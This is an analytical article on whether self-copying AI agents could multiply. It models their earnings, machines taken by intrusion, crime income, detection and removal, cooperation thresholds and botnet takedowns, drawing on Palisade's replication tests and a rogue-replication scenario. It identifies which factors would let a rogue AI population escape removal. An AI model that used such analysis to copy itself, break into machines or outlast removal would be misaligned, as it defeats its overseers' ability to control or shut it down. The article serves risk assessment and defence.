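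Qu and colleagues nevertheless consider self-supporting agents a near-term possibility, since models are improving and the cost of running them is falling quickly. They cite a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run. They also concede that there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long, and that few tests measure income and running costs together. The 2026 results are consistent with that caution. The agents could order, price and sell, but their shops failed because the agents made too many small mistakes and had too few customers.

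### Why earnings fall as copies multiply

Even if one copy made a good living, a thousand copies might not. They have the same skills, so they look for the same work. Suppose customers will spend a total of $M$ dollars an hour on whatever the copies can sell. Once $N$ copies are sharing that market, each earns $M/N$, and the reinvestment formula gives

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = \frac{M - CN}{F}$$

Growth stops at $N = M/C$, where each copy earns just enough to pay its rent. If copies pay rent a week in advance, $F/C$ is one week, so the gap between the population and this ceiling shrinks by 63 percent every week. A more profitable trade speeds up early growth, but only a larger market raises the ceiling.

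Customers were paying roughly $90 billion a year for AI services in early 2026. If copies took 1 percent of that, they would receive about $103,000 an hour, enough to rent 37,000 H100s at $2.74 an hour each. The blog writer, which earned about ten cents per post, appears to have a much smaller market. A thousand such agents publishing two million posts a week would not find a thousand times as many readers.

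Copies would also compete with AI that people and companies run. Anyone can rent the same chips and download the same open model, so any task that pays well above the cost of computing attracts others who will do it for less. If competition pushed earnings down to 10 percent above rent, a population of copies that paid its rent a week in advance would take about seven weeks to double. Companies also have advantages that a replicator lacks, including cheaper long-term contracts for chips, a reputation, and a legal identity that customers can sue.

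The vending simulation is a small example of how hard it is to avoid price competition. The three models could write to one another and began to coordinate their prices. Vending Times reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Copies of a single model might cooperate better, but outsiders could still undercut them.

Qu and colleagues note that platforms change their rules and niches become less profitable over time, so an agent has to keep finding new ones. They consider this adaptation unreliable at present, because an agent that changes its own methods often gets worse at things it could do before.

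Copies would also usually need a legal identity to earn and spend money. Akamai's terms require a valid credit card, and the company asks customers to request access to its largest graphics cards. Banks and freelance platforms check their clients' identities. In every shop described above, people supplied the legal identity. Andon Labs signed the lease on its San Francisco store and formally employs Luna's staff. When an employee asked for an advance on her pay, Luna offered to send it through the payment app Venmo, although Luna had no account there.

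Cryptocurrency avoids some identity requirements, because whoever holds the key to a wallet controls the money in it, and some sellers of computing accept it. But an agent that relies on cryptocurrency has fewer machines to choose from and can work only for customers who pay in it. Both restrictions reduce its surplus. Identity requirements also constrain a growing population more than a single agent, since a thousand accounts that behave alike are easier to notice than one.

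Crime is another possible source of income. People reported $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime to the FBI in 2024. If copies took all of it, they would receive $1.9 million an hour, enough to rent about 690,000 H100s, or 1.4 percent of the world's stock. The worldwide figure is larger, because many victims never report their losses and the FBI total mostly covers the United States. But human criminals already take this money, and copies would have to compete with them for it, so copies could expect only a small part.

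### Machines that someone else pays for

A sponsor can take the place of customers. The Stockholm café and Andon Market have stayed open because somebody covers their losses, and a developer, a government or an enthusiast could do the same for a population of copies. One million dollars rents about 2,200 H100s for a week, so sponsored copies can reach the thousands very quickly without earning anything. After that, their number grows only as fast as the sponsor's payments.

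Copies that take over machines instead of renting them don't have to pay rent or save for an advance payment. The reinvestment formula no longer applies, and the population can grow as fast as it can find machines, enter them and copy itself. It has less room to grow, however, because suitable machines are scarce and perhaps only about 6,000 AI servers are within reach of copies acting on their own. Owners also have a reason to look for the intruder, since a server with eight H100s rents for about $530 a day at current prices. They would soon notice the loss of a customer's server in their accounts, but may not notice the loss of an idle one.

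Earnings from taken machines could also help pay for rented ones. Suppose every copy earned $1.20 an hour, like the blog writer. A copy on a rented H100 would lose $1.54 an hour, but one on a taken machine would keep everything it earned. Four taken machines could then cover the losses of about three rented ones. The rented copies would add to the population without adding to its growth rate, and they would disappear soon after the owners of the taken machines recovered them.

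## Detection and removal: when losses outrun additions

Estimates that AI agents could double in number every few hours assume that nobody removes any copies. In practice, owners want their machines back, providers close accounts that break their rules, and security teams look for intruders. If people remove copies faster than the copies multiply, the population shrinks, even if it could still spread to many more machines.

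### How long a copy has to last

Suppose that an attempt at copying takes a time $T$ and succeeds with probability $p$, and that a copy lasts for an average time $L$ before someone removes it. Each copy then makes $p/T$ new ones per unit of time, and the removal rate is $1/L$. The growth rate is

$$r = \frac{p}{T} - \frac{1}{L}$$

The population grows only if this is positive, which means that

$$\frac{pL}{T} > 1$$

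The left-hand side is the reproduction number, so the shortest average lifetime that allows growth is $T/p$. The table gives this lifetime for three of the success rates in Palisade's experiment, first at the experiment's 54 minutes per attempt and then with a day of searching added to each.

| Success probability | Minimum lifetime at 54 minutes per attempt | Minimum lifetime with a day of searching |
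|---|---|---|
| 6% | 15 hours | 17 days |
| 33% | 2 hours 44 minutes | 3 days |
| 81% | 67 minutes | 31 hours |

These figures assume that attempts finish at random moments. If every attempt takes exactly 54 minutes, removal often interrupts one that is nearly complete, and the minimum at 81 percent rises to about 91 minutes. The minimum at 6 percent hardly changes.

Faster removal has little effect until the average lifetime of a copy nears the minimum needed for growth. With a success rate of 33 percent and 54 minutes per attempt, the population doubles every 1.9 hours if nobody removes anything and every 2.1 hours if copies last a day on average. A defender who cuts the average lifetime from two weeks to one day therefore barely slows this replicator. If copies last four hours, the population doubles every 6 hours, and if they last three, every 21 hours. Cutting the average lifetime from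 three hours to two and a half makes the population shrink.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, tracks dwell time, the time between a break-in and its detection, in the incidents it investigates. The median was 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). It was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who had taken IT jobs at the companies they targeted. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52 percent of all cases.

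Fourteen days is 22 times the minimum lifetime a population needs to grow at a success rate of 6 percent, and 300 times the minimum at 81 percent. If copies lasted that long, removal would lower the growth rate of a population with a 33 percent success rate by less than 1 percent. Removal would matter only for slow replicators. A population that takes a day to find each target and succeeds 6 percent of the time needs an average lifetime of 17 days to grow, so 14 days would be slightly too short.

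Mandiant's median is only a rough guide to how long an AI copy would last. It measures how long an organisation takes to notice a human intruder, who may be using one machine or hundreds. Removal then takes further time. But according to Mandiant (2026), the intruders who stay longest often settle on devices at the edge of a network that lack standard monitoring. These are typically routers and similar equipment, with far too little memory for a 54 GB model. A server with eight H100s is worth much more, so its owner has more reason to check what it is doing. Two weeks is probably too long an estimate for copies on such servers, though there is little evidence on how much shorter it should be.

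People will usually discover a growing population sooner than a single intruder, because every copy gives them another chance. Suppose the number of copies doubles every two hours and each one has a 50 percent chance of discovery within 14 days. The expected number of discoveries reaches one after 15 hours, when there are about 170 copies. Sixteen hours later there would be 50,000, about the number that 0.1 percent of the world's AI chips could run. An early discovery helps only if defenders can use what they learn from one copy to remove most of the others within hours.

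### Power, traffic and bills

Some signs of growth increase with the number of copies and are hard to avoid at scale. Fifty thousand H100s running at full power need about 70 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. Renting them at $2.74 an hour each costs $3.3 million a day, and the copies need a source for that money. If the copies have taken over the machines instead, the owners have hardware that uses electricity without earning anything.

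Copying also causes traffic. If a model's weights take up 54 GB, growing from 25,000 copies to 50,000 in two hours requires transferring 1.35 million GB, an average of 1.5 terabits per second. The load on any one network could be modest because the machines would be in many places, but each site would receive an unexplained 54 GB download.

Kimwolf, a recent replicator, was a botnet, a network of infected devices under an operator's control. It was made up largely of Android TV boxes. According to CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say*, its traffic drew wide attention in late October 2025, when Kimwolf briefly took first place in a worldwide ranking of Internet domains.

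Totals like these, like the heat from Freitas's nanomachines, become noticeable late. If people notice a population only when it reaches 1 percent of its final size, 6.6 doublings remain. Copies that double every two hours would finish those in 13 hours, and monitoring ten times as sensitive would add only seven more hours of warning. Copies that pay for their own machines and double every 10 days would take more than two months, so someone checking the accounts might notice in time.

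### Reaction times for worms

In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore and colleagues simulated how quickly defenders would have to react to a worm like Code Red. They compared two defenses. Address blacklisting blocks traffic from each infected machine once defenders identify it. Content filtering blocks traffic containing the worm's code, whichever machine sends it. They counted a defense as completely effective if it kept infections below 1 percent of vulnerable machines for 24 hours in 95 percent of runs.

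Blacklisting met this standard only when defenders blocked each machine within 20 minutes of its infection. The simulated worm probed 10 addresses per second and had 360,000 vulnerable machines to find, so each copy infected another about every 20 minutes. Under the lifetime condition, the population can grow only if a copy has time to make one new infection before defenders block it. By the same reasoning, defenders would have had 33 to 38 minutes against the real Code Red, which grew more slowly.

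Content filtering gave defenders two hours, because they need to identify the worm only once. The worm spreads freely until they do, and then it stops everywhere. In two hours, one infected machine becomes about 400 on average, still far below 1 percent of 360,000. If $n$ is the number of infections that defenders can tolerate and $r$ is the growth rate, blacklisting has to work within $1/r$ and filtering within about $(\ln n)/r$. Filtering therefore gives defenders several times as long, but both times are short against a fast worm. Moore and colleagues found that filtering had to start within two minutes against a worm sending 1,000 probes per second.

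Slammer would have left even less time, because its e-folding time was about 9 seconds. Blacklisting would have had to catch each infected machine within that time. A universal filter would have had to start working within about a minute, before the worm reached 1 percent of its hosts. Moore and colleagues observed that during Code Red, administrators could not routinely intervene in less than 24 hours. Slammer infected most of its hosts within ten minutes, so people could only clean up afterwards.

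These reaction times assume that every network takes part. With a two-hour reaction time, the simulated worm infected more than a quarter of vulnerable machines when only 75 percent of the Internet's member networks had filters on their customer networks. Filters at the 40 largest Internet providers held it below 5 percent, because these providers carry other networks' traffic as well as their own.

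Faster worms could spread through small gaps in the filtering. Filters at the 100 largest providers could not keep infections below 18 percent against a worm making 100 probes per second, even if they reacted in under a second. Moore and colleagues attribute this to the 0.3 percent of paths between networks that stayed open. In their data, 1.1 percent of paths between individual machines stayed open, so infections by this worm would still double about every two hours, or 11 times in a day.

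To stop growth, defenders must block more than $1 - 1/R$ of a replicator's attempts to spread, where $R$ is the reproduction number without blocking. Early in its outbreak, each copy of Code Red infected about 40 machines a day, and it took sixteen days for most owners to fix the flaw. A copy that lasted sixteen days at that rate would have $R = 640$, and defenders would have to block 99.8 percent of its attempts. Faster removal reduces the share they must block. If copies lasted only an hour, $R$ would be 1.7, and blocking just over 40 percent would be enough.

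Slowing the worm has a similar effect. Moore and colleagues cite a proposal by Williamson to limit how often each computer can contact machines it has not contacted before. If every computer did this, a worm could spread up to ten times more slowly. Growth would still be exponential, but the time available for blacklisting would increase from 20 minutes to more than three hours.

### Removing many copies at once

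WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files and demanded a ransom, began spreading on 12 May 2017 through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Each new copy first tried to contact an unregistered web address and stopped if it got an answer. About seven hours into the outbreak, Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered the address to study the worm, without knowing that this would shut down every new copy that could reach it.

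The switch did not recover files that WannaCry had already encrypted, and it did not protect networks that could not reach the address. Within days, other people had released versions that checked a different address. Microsoft had published a patch for the flaw two months before the outbreak, but many computer owners had not installed it.

Few worms have a switch like WannaCry's, but other actions can also affect many copies at once. They differ in what they leave behind.

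| Action | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning one machine | One copy | All other copies, and a machine that may still be vulnerable |
| Patching a flaw everywhere | New infections through that flaw | Running copies and other ways in |
| Revoking a key or closing an account | Every copy that uses it | Copies with other accounts |
| A provider shutting down a model | Every session on its service | Copies that have their own weights |
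| Seizing a botnet's command servers | The operator's control | The infected devices |

Cleaning machines one at a time raises the removal rate, so the lifetime condition determines whether it is enough. Patching mainly reduces additions. Removing many copies at once shrinks the population, which then grows again at its old rate unless something else has changed. If one copy in 100 survives, the population recovers in 6.6 doublings, or about 13 hours at two hours per doubling. Defenders would have to repeat the removal at least that often to keep the population from growing past its old size.

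An AI agent that runs on a company's service is the easiest kind to remove completely, because the company can end every session. No single company can do this to an open model whose weights are on thousands of separate machines.

Mass removal also depends on copies being alike. Content filtering works because all copies of a worm contain the same code. Moore and colleagues point out that if every copy were different, filtering would be no better than blacklisting. An AI-driven worm that finds a different way into each machine would lose only some of its routes when people patch one flaw.

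### Botnets after a takedown

On 19 March 2026 the United States seized domains and servers belonging to the Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad botnets. On the same day, Canada and Germany acted against their operators. According to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026), the four botnets had infected more than three million devices, mostly video recorders, web cameras and routers. The operators rented out the botnets for attacks that flood a target with traffic, some at about 30 terabits per second.

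Defenders had already spent months removing the command servers one at a time. Clubic's *Comment ces chercheurs tentent d'enrayer les botnets Kimwolf et Aisuru* reports that Black Lotus Labs, the research team at network company Lumen, blocked more than 550 of them in four months. Each time, the operators set up new ones within a few hours. The team turned to Kimwolf's servers after the botnet had grown to about 800,000 devices by mid-October 2025.

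The coordinated takedown was more disruptive, but CyberScoop reports that Kimwolf was running again months later. It was using a version that had been active since February, before the seizure. Researchers do not know whether the original operators or someone else built that version. In May, police arrested a Canadian man accused of running the botnet.

The number of very large attacks did not fall straight away either. Cloudflare (2026), a company that protects websites from such attacks, counted 805 above one terabit per second in the second quarter, which began 13 days after the takedown. That was more than six times the first-quarter count. The count fell to 251 in the third quarter, and Cloudflare links this drop to the takedown. But 251 is still nearly twice the first-quarter count, and the delay makes it hard to say how much of the drop the takedown caused. Attack counts also depend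 on how often customers rent a botnet, not only on its size.

Removing a replicator without fixing the vulnerable machines leaves them available to others. On 2 January 2026, the security firm Synthient published the flaw behind the Kimwolf botnet's rapid growth, which slowed the botnet somewhat. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) notes that several other botnets have since copied Kimwolf's way of spreading and compete for the same devices.

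DanaBot, a program that steals banking details, followed a similar course. Police disrupted it in May 2025 in Operation Endgame, and *New Danabot Windows version appears in the threat landscape after May disruption* (Paganini, 2025) reports that a new version was in use by November. CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cybersecurity service, also put the gap at six months.

People rebuilt these botnets, so the cases are better evidence of criminals' persistence than of how a population regrows from surviving copies. A population of AI agents without human operators would have nobody to restart it if every copy disappeared. But copies that could repair and redeploy themselves might recover faster than DanaBot, whose operators took months to rebuild it.

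### When more agents make each other more successful

The lifetime condition treats each copy's chance of success as fixed. Erin Crawley and Hidenori Tanaka, of Harvard and NTT Research, consider agents that become more successful by working together. In their model, losses that contain a small group may fail to contain a large one.

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, count as a unit any active AI system that can help add further ones, whether it is a new copy or a recruit. They begin with agents that work alone. During an interval $\tau$, each of the $N$ units makes one attempt, which succeeds with probability $q$ and then adds $\kappa$ units on average. Over the same interval, the population loses a fraction $\mu$ of its units. This gives

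$$\tau\frac{dN}{dt} = N(\kappa q - \mu)$$

The population grows if $q$ is above $\mu/\kappa$. When each success adds one unit, this is equivalent to the lifetime condition, because a unit that faces a risk $\mu$ in every interval lasts $\tau/\mu$ on average. The threshold applies to the ability of each agent and not to the number of agents, since doubling the number doubles both additions and losses.

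In the second version, all the units make one joint attempt per interval, with a probability of success $p(N)$ that depends on their number. If the attempt succeeds, every unit can add $\kappa$ others, as when a single discovery opens a way in for all of them. The equation becomes

$$\tau\frac{dN}{dt} = N\left[\kappa\,p(N) - \mu\right]$$

To find $p(N)$, Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. They assume that each further level of depth solves a constant fraction of the cases that have failed so far, but that it also multiplies the work by a constant factor. If $N$ agents can share the work without duplicating it, the probability of failure falls as a power of their number:

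$$p(N) = 1 - (1 - p_{\text{ref}})\left(\frac{N}{N_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{-\beta}$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the success rate measured in a test with $N_{\text{ref}}$ agents. The parameter $\beta$, the collaboration gain, describes how much extra agents help. Growth begins where $p(N)$ reaches the required success rate, $p_{\text{crit}} = \mu/\kappa$, and solving for $N$ gives the critical population size:

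$$N_{\text{crit}} = N_{\text{ref}}\left(\frac{f_{\text{ref}}}{f_{\text{crit}}}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here $f_{\text{ref}} = 1 - p_{\text{ref}}$ and $f_{\text{crit}} = 1 - p_{\text{crit}}$ are the corresponding failure rates.

In the paper's example, 16 agents succeed 10 percent of the time, but growth requires 20 percent. With $\beta = 0.035$, lowering the failure rate from 90 to 80 percent requires $16 \times (0.9/0.8)^{28.6}$, or about 463 agents. A laboratory that tested 16 agents would see their number shrink, although a population of 500 of the same agents would grow.

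Some species need a minimum number of members before births exceed deaths. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found with Edith Bowen in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

The threshold is extremely sensitive to the collaboration gain, because $\beta$ appears in the exponent as $1/\beta$.

| Collaboration gain $\beta$ | Fall in the failure rate when the population doubles | Critical population size |
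|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.4% | About 5,800 |
| 0.035 | 2.4% | About 463 |
| 0.05 | 3.4% | About 170 |

Existing measurements do not narrow this range much. Crawley and Tanaka fitted $\beta$ to OpenAI's published results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents. On a test of writing attacks for known software flaws, they got values from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning each agent did. With the other numbers in the example unchanged, those values give thresholds from 88 to 1,800 agents. Each fit uses only three data points, and neither of the tests they examined involved adding agents to a population. They present the fits only as a check that the results are consistent with the model.

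The required success rate matters just as much, and defenders can influence it. If they raise losses by a quarter, so that growth requires a success rate of 25 percent instead of 20, the threshold in the example rises from 463 to about 2,900. If losses fall by a quarter, the threshold drops to 82.

### Chance, losses and scarcity

Just above the threshold, growth would be slow. Assume that each success adds one agent for every existing agent, and that each agent has a 20 percent risk of removal per 54-minute interval. A population of 1,000 would then succeed 22 percent of the time and take about 29 hours to double. A population of a million would succeed only 39 percent of the time.

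The growth equation also describes an average, and most populations would fall below it. Because all the agents share one attempt, they succeed or fail together. With the same numbers, a success multiplies the population by 1.8 and a failure multiplies it by 0.8. At the threshold, one attempt in five succeeds, and after one success and four failures the population is at 74 percent of its starting size. The average stays constant only because a few populations become very large. For a typical population to grow, the success rate has to exceed 27.5 percent, which takes about 7,800 agents instead of 463. The difference would be much smaller if each success added only a few percent to the population.

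Crawley and Tanaka assume that every unit faces the same risk of removal at any population size, though they note that larger populations might be easier to detect. Kimwolf's size attracted researchers and police. Even a small increase in risk as the population grows would prevent takeoff, because at 463 agents, doubling the population raises the success rate by only about two percentage points. If the fraction lost also rose by a tenth with each doubling, say from 20 to 22 percent, additions would never overtake losses.

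The share of copies lost each day could also fall as the population grows. Suppose responders can clean 100 machines a day, however many have copies on them. If each copy needs a day to find a target and succeeds a third of the time, it adds about one copy every three days. Responders can then keep up with about 300 copies but not with more. This creates a critical population size even if the agents never cooperate, and that size falls as the copies spread faster.

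The other assumption is that machines, credentials and agents to recruit never become scarce. The botnets competing for Kimwolf's devices suggest that they can, and suitable AI servers are much rarer than vulnerable TV boxes. A logistic equation adds scarcity to the example by reducing additions in proportion to the remaining capacity, with the limit set at 0.1% of the world's AI chips.

| Model | Room for | Population grows between |
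|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters, 1 chip | 50,000 copies | About 500 and 16,000 copies |
| 122 billion parameters, 2 chips | 25,000 copies | About 550 and 6,500 copies |
| 1,000 billion parameters, 16 chips | 3,100 copies | Never |

For the two smaller models, the scarcity of places barely changes the threshold, but growth stops well before the machines run out. The largest model never takes off, because places become scarce before enough agents gather. It could take off with a higher collaboration gain or fewer losses.

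Growth would stop sooner if each success gave access to only a limited number of machines. Crawley and Tanaka assume that the gains from a success are proportional to the population, however large it is. If each success instead gave access to a network with room for 100 new copies, a population that lost a fifth of its members per interval could never stay above 500, even if every attempt succeeded. At a success rate of 20 percent, it could not stay above 100.

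Crawley and Tanaka also tried other assumptions about teamwork. If agents duplicate some of each other's work, the threshold in their example rises to about 1,700. If large groups are so hard to coordinate that extra agents do harm, the population grows only when it has between about 760 and 2,600 agents. They do not claim that any existing population is near a threshold, and they describe the model as a framework for discussion, not a source of precise predictions.

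They recommend that laboratories run gradually larger groups of agents in controlled environments, measure how success changes with group size, and repeat this for each new model. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but it has published results on cybersecurity tasks only for groups of up to 16 agents.

Measuring $\beta$ precisely enough would take many trials. In the example, doubling the group from 16 to 32 agents would raise the success rate from 10 percent to 11.2 percent if $\beta$ is 0.02, and to 13.1 percent if it is 0.05. A laboratory would need roughly a thousand trials with 32 agents to tell these apart, even though the threshold is 5,800 agents if $\beta$ is 0.02 and only 170 if it is 0.05. Larger groups would show a clearer difference, but they cost more to run, and testing them safely requires an environment that can contain them if they begin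 to multiply.

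## Combining the limits: a worked estimate for AI agents

To copy itself, an AI agent has to find a machine, pay for it or break into it, move a model there and start it. These steps happen one after another, so their times add up, and the slowest step largely determines the total.

Separate ways of getting machines combine differently, because a population can use several at once. Crawley and Tanaka mention four: running agents on stolen access keys, putting an open model on computers the agents have broken into, moving their own weights to outside servers, and recruiting agents that are already running. Each route adds copies at its own rate, and these rates add up, so the fastest route dominates. The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic* quotes Anthropic as saying that a swarm of different models spreading in different ways on different hardware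 might be a more realistic worst case than a single model.

Removal is then subtracted from the total:

$$r = \sum_{\text{routes}} \frac{1}{T_{\text{find}} + T_{\text{pay}} + T_{\text{copy}}/p} - \frac{1}{L}$$

Here $T_{\text{find}}$ is the time a copy needs to find a machine, $T_{\text{pay}}$ is the time it needs to save up for one, $T_{\text{copy}}$ is the time one copying attempt takes, $p$ is the success probability, and $L$ is the average lifetime of a copy. Copies pay nothing for a machine they break into, so $T_{\text{pay}}$ is zero in that case. Machines for rent are easy to find, so $T_{\text{find}}$ is close to zero for them.

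The rates add fully only if the routes do not compete for the same machines or the same agents' time. One copy can run many sessions, so some sessions can search while others earn money.

Dividing only the copying time by $p$ also assumes that an agent can try again on the same machine after a failure. This is plausible for some failures. Air and colleagues found that late failures usually happened because a transfer timed out or a model ran out of room for its working text. But if a failure alerts the owner and the agent has to look for another machine, the search time must be divided by $p$ too.

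### One population, stage by stage

The example below uses a model with 27 billion parameters, the size that Palisade sent across the Internet.

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | 54 minutes per attempt, one in three succeeds | Measured on deliberately weak machines |
| Search | 5 days per usable machine | Guess |
| Lifetime | 4 days | Guess; the median for human intruders is 14 days |
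| Money | Each copy has $2.26 an hour to spare | Earnings of $5, rent of $2.74; more than agents have earned |
| Advance payment | One week's rent, $460 | Assumed, as in the earlier examples |
| Room | 50,000 copies | 0.1 percent of the world's AI chips; a judgement |

At $2.26 an hour, saving $460 takes 8.5 days. For simplicity, this estimate uses the same rate for every copy, although a copy running on a hacked machine would pay no rent and could save more.

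| Stage | Growth rate per day | Binding limit | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak machines everywhere, no removal | 8.9 | Copying | 1.9 hours |
| Each machine takes 5 days to find, no removal | 0.20 | Search | 3.5 days |
| The same, but copies last 4 days | −0.05 | Removal | None; halves every 13 days |
| Copies only rent machines, no removal | 0.12 | Reinvested earnings | 6 days |
| Copies break in and rent, and last 4 days | 0.06 | No single limit | 11 days |
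| No spare machines left | 0.0025 | Chip supply | 9 months |

If weak machines were everywhere, one copy would become 10,000 in about 25 hours, and the population would reach its limit of 50,000 in 29 hours. If each replication also required five days of search, reaching that limit would take 55 days, even with the same model, skill and connection.

A four-day lifetime then turns growth into decline, because each copy needs slightly more than five days to replace itself. Copies that only rented machines would also decline if they lasted four days, halving in number every five days. Together, the two routes add 0.31 copies per existing copy per day, which exceeds the 0.25 lost to removal. A defender who checked each route separately would miss that the combination can sustain growth.

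If rates are constant and copies are independent, a single founder's descendants would die out about 80 percent of the time, usually while they are still few. With 20 founders, the chance that all their descendants would die out is about 1 percent. A surviving population would take roughly six months to reach 50,000.

The last row applies once the copies hold every machine they can get, so that their number grows only with the supply of chips.

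### Which assumptions matter

The next table starts from the case where copies both break in and rent, in which the number of copies doubles every 11 days, and changes one assumption at a time. A success rate of one in three cannot rise tenfold, so the table uses 100 percent instead.

| Assumption | Ten times better for the copies | Ten times worse |
|---|---|---|
| Copy time | Doubles in 10.3 days | Doubles in 40 days |
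| Success rate | Doubles in 10.5 days | Doubles in 40 days |
| Search time | Doubles in 11 hours | Halves in 6 days |
| Lifetime | Doubles in 2.4 days | Halves in 8 hours |
| Money to spare | Doubles in 17 hours | Halves in 16 days |
| Room | Doubles in 11 days | Doubles in 11 days |

Researchers have measured copy time and success rate best, but these matter least in this estimate. Search time, lifetime and earnings each determine whether the population grows at all, and there is little evidence on any of them. Palisade did not test searching at scale, and no one has measured how long an AI copy lasts on a server it uses without the owner's permission.

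Ten times as much room would leave the early doubling time unchanged and delay the levelling off by 37 days.

Additions and losses also nearly balance in this example, which exaggerates the effect of every input. If copies lasted 14 days, the population would double every 2.9 days, and making each copying attempt take ten times as long would increase the doubling time only to 3.5 days.

If weak machines are everywhere, the ranking reverses, and copying speed matters more than lifetime. Copying ten times as fast would cut the doubling time from 1.9 hours to 11 minutes, while a four-day lifetime would add only three minutes to the 1.9 hours. If the agent loses its target whenever an attempt fails, success rate matters as much as search time. If one attempt in three succeeded, each new copy would take 15 days of searching and copying instead of five, and even the population that breaks into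 some machines and rents others would shrink.

### The Rogue Replication Timeline

Alvin Ånestrand, who blogs about AI forecasting, gives numbers for such a population in a story, *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025). The story branches off from AI 2027, a well-known scenario of very fast AI progress. In early 2026 in Ånestrand's version, developers build the first AI that can copy itself across cloud services. The spread begins about six months later, when someone makes a capable enough model available for anyone to download.

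Some people run the model carelessly, and others deliberately send it out with money and instructions to multiply. About 100,000 copies are running by November 2026, about a million in early 2027 and 1.7 million by mid-2027. In November 2026, 70 percent of the copies work to earn money, which they spend mostly on more computing, and another 20 percent carry out cyberwarfare with government resources. Authorities shut down the most harmful copies but cannot remove them all without closing most data centres.

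If the spread began with one copy in July, the number of copies would have to double about every 8 days to reach 100,000 by mid-November. If people launched 1,000 copies at the start, it would have to double every three weeks. Growth then slows, with an implied doubling time of four to six weeks during the increase to a million and about four months during the increase to 1.7 million. Ånestrand expects the numbers to approach what he calls saturation, where various bottlenecks make further increases difficult.

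These speeds are much slower than Palisade's copying times would allow, but they fit a population that needs money to grow. At a rent of $2.74 an hour, paid a week ahead, each copy must earn about $4.40 an hour for the population to double every 8 days, or about $3.40 for it to double every three weeks, even if nobody removes any copies. The agents that have tried to make money online by themselves earned $1.20 an hour or less. Ånestrand's copies can manage with lower earnings because many start with money from their owners and many turn to crime.

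The later numbers are harder to reconcile with the supply of chips. At the present rate of growth, the world will have about 80 million H100-equivalents in mid-2027. If each of the 1.7 million copies needed its own 16 H100s, they would take up a third of this stock. If "instances" means agents that share weights, each might need 0.8 to 4 H100-equivalents, or 2 to 9 percent of the stock in total. Renting this smaller amount at $2.74 an hour per H100-equivalent would cost between $33 billion and $163 billion a year. In early 2026, customers worldwide paid about $90 billion a year for AI services.

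By the same conversion, 0.1 percent of the stock would support only 20,000 to 100,000 agents. Ånestrand's projected population exceeds that because governments deploy agents, owners finance them, and cloud companies profit from renting to them. The projection is better read as a forecast of what people would do with self-copying AI than of how far copies could spread on their own.

A reader commenting on *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* on the forum LessWrong thought the scenario underrated persuasion, and expected many copies to spend their early efforts building up groups of human supporters. Ånestrand replied that he had initially expected larger effects, but that a model with roughly human ability at many tasks would be so large that there could be only "a few million instances at most". He is right that the number of chips each copy needs limits how many copies can run. But the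 reader's objection has some merit, because the number of copies also depends on what share of the chips they hold. That share could plausibly vary a hundredfold, and supporters could raise it by providing machines, bank accounts and legal identities.

Another commenter doubted that the spread would begin at all, arguing that AI companies would use their own stronger models to examine any open release and, if it looked dangerous, lobby for laws against open models. Events in 2026 do not support this so far, since the three Qwen models that copied themselves in Palisade's tests are all free to download.

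The scenario's dates for capability were fairly close. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, did best in Palisade's tests, although it installed another model's weights instead of its own. In October, Anthropic said that small models could do many of the steps in replication but could not reliably complete the whole sequence. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that they would manage it by the end of the year if they kept improving at the same rate, and that Anthropic expects such systems to spread slowly.

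There is no public record of the population the scenario describes. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reports that in May, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly knew of nobody who had spread a language model this way outside a laboratory. The scenario would have had tens of thousands of copies running by mid-October, but experts were still arguing then about whether it could happen.

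Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) quotes Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who found "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's post. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said the likelihood was unknown, but neither zero nor certain. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Anthropic had not shown replication through commercial data centres.

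The agents that recruited one another in July all ran on OpenAI's own machines. A small population elsewhere could exist unnoticed, but the power use and rent of 100,000 copies would be hard to miss.

The absence of a population of copies is weak evidence about what the copies could do if someone launched them. Ånestrand also expected little from the early ones. In *What if Agent-4 breaks out?*, which he wrote while preparing the scenario, he calls the AIs that replicate from mid-2026 "too dumb to be a major concern".

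### Common errors

The easiest mistake is to assume that early exponential growth will continue. Palisade built a public simulator that uses the copying times and success rates from its experiment and assumes an unlimited supply of targets. In it, Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies within 12 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*. That matches 81 percent growth every 45 minutes for 16 rounds. Another 12 hours at that rate gives about 176 million copies. At two H100s each, the copies would need every AI chip in the world before the 22nd hour. Palisade's researchers call the result an upper limit, not a realistic baseline, but people can easily repeat the 13,000 figure without that warning.

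Laboratory success rates can be as misleading as the exponential. O'Reilly compared Palisade's test environments to "soft jelly" and expected much worse results in a company with even moderate monitoring.

Suppose one machine in a hundred is as weak as Palisade's, the others are impossible to enter, and an agent spends 54 minutes on each machine before moving on. At Qwen3.6-27B's success rate, the doubling time rises from 1.9 hours to about 8 days. A measured rate can also be too low if the test is old.

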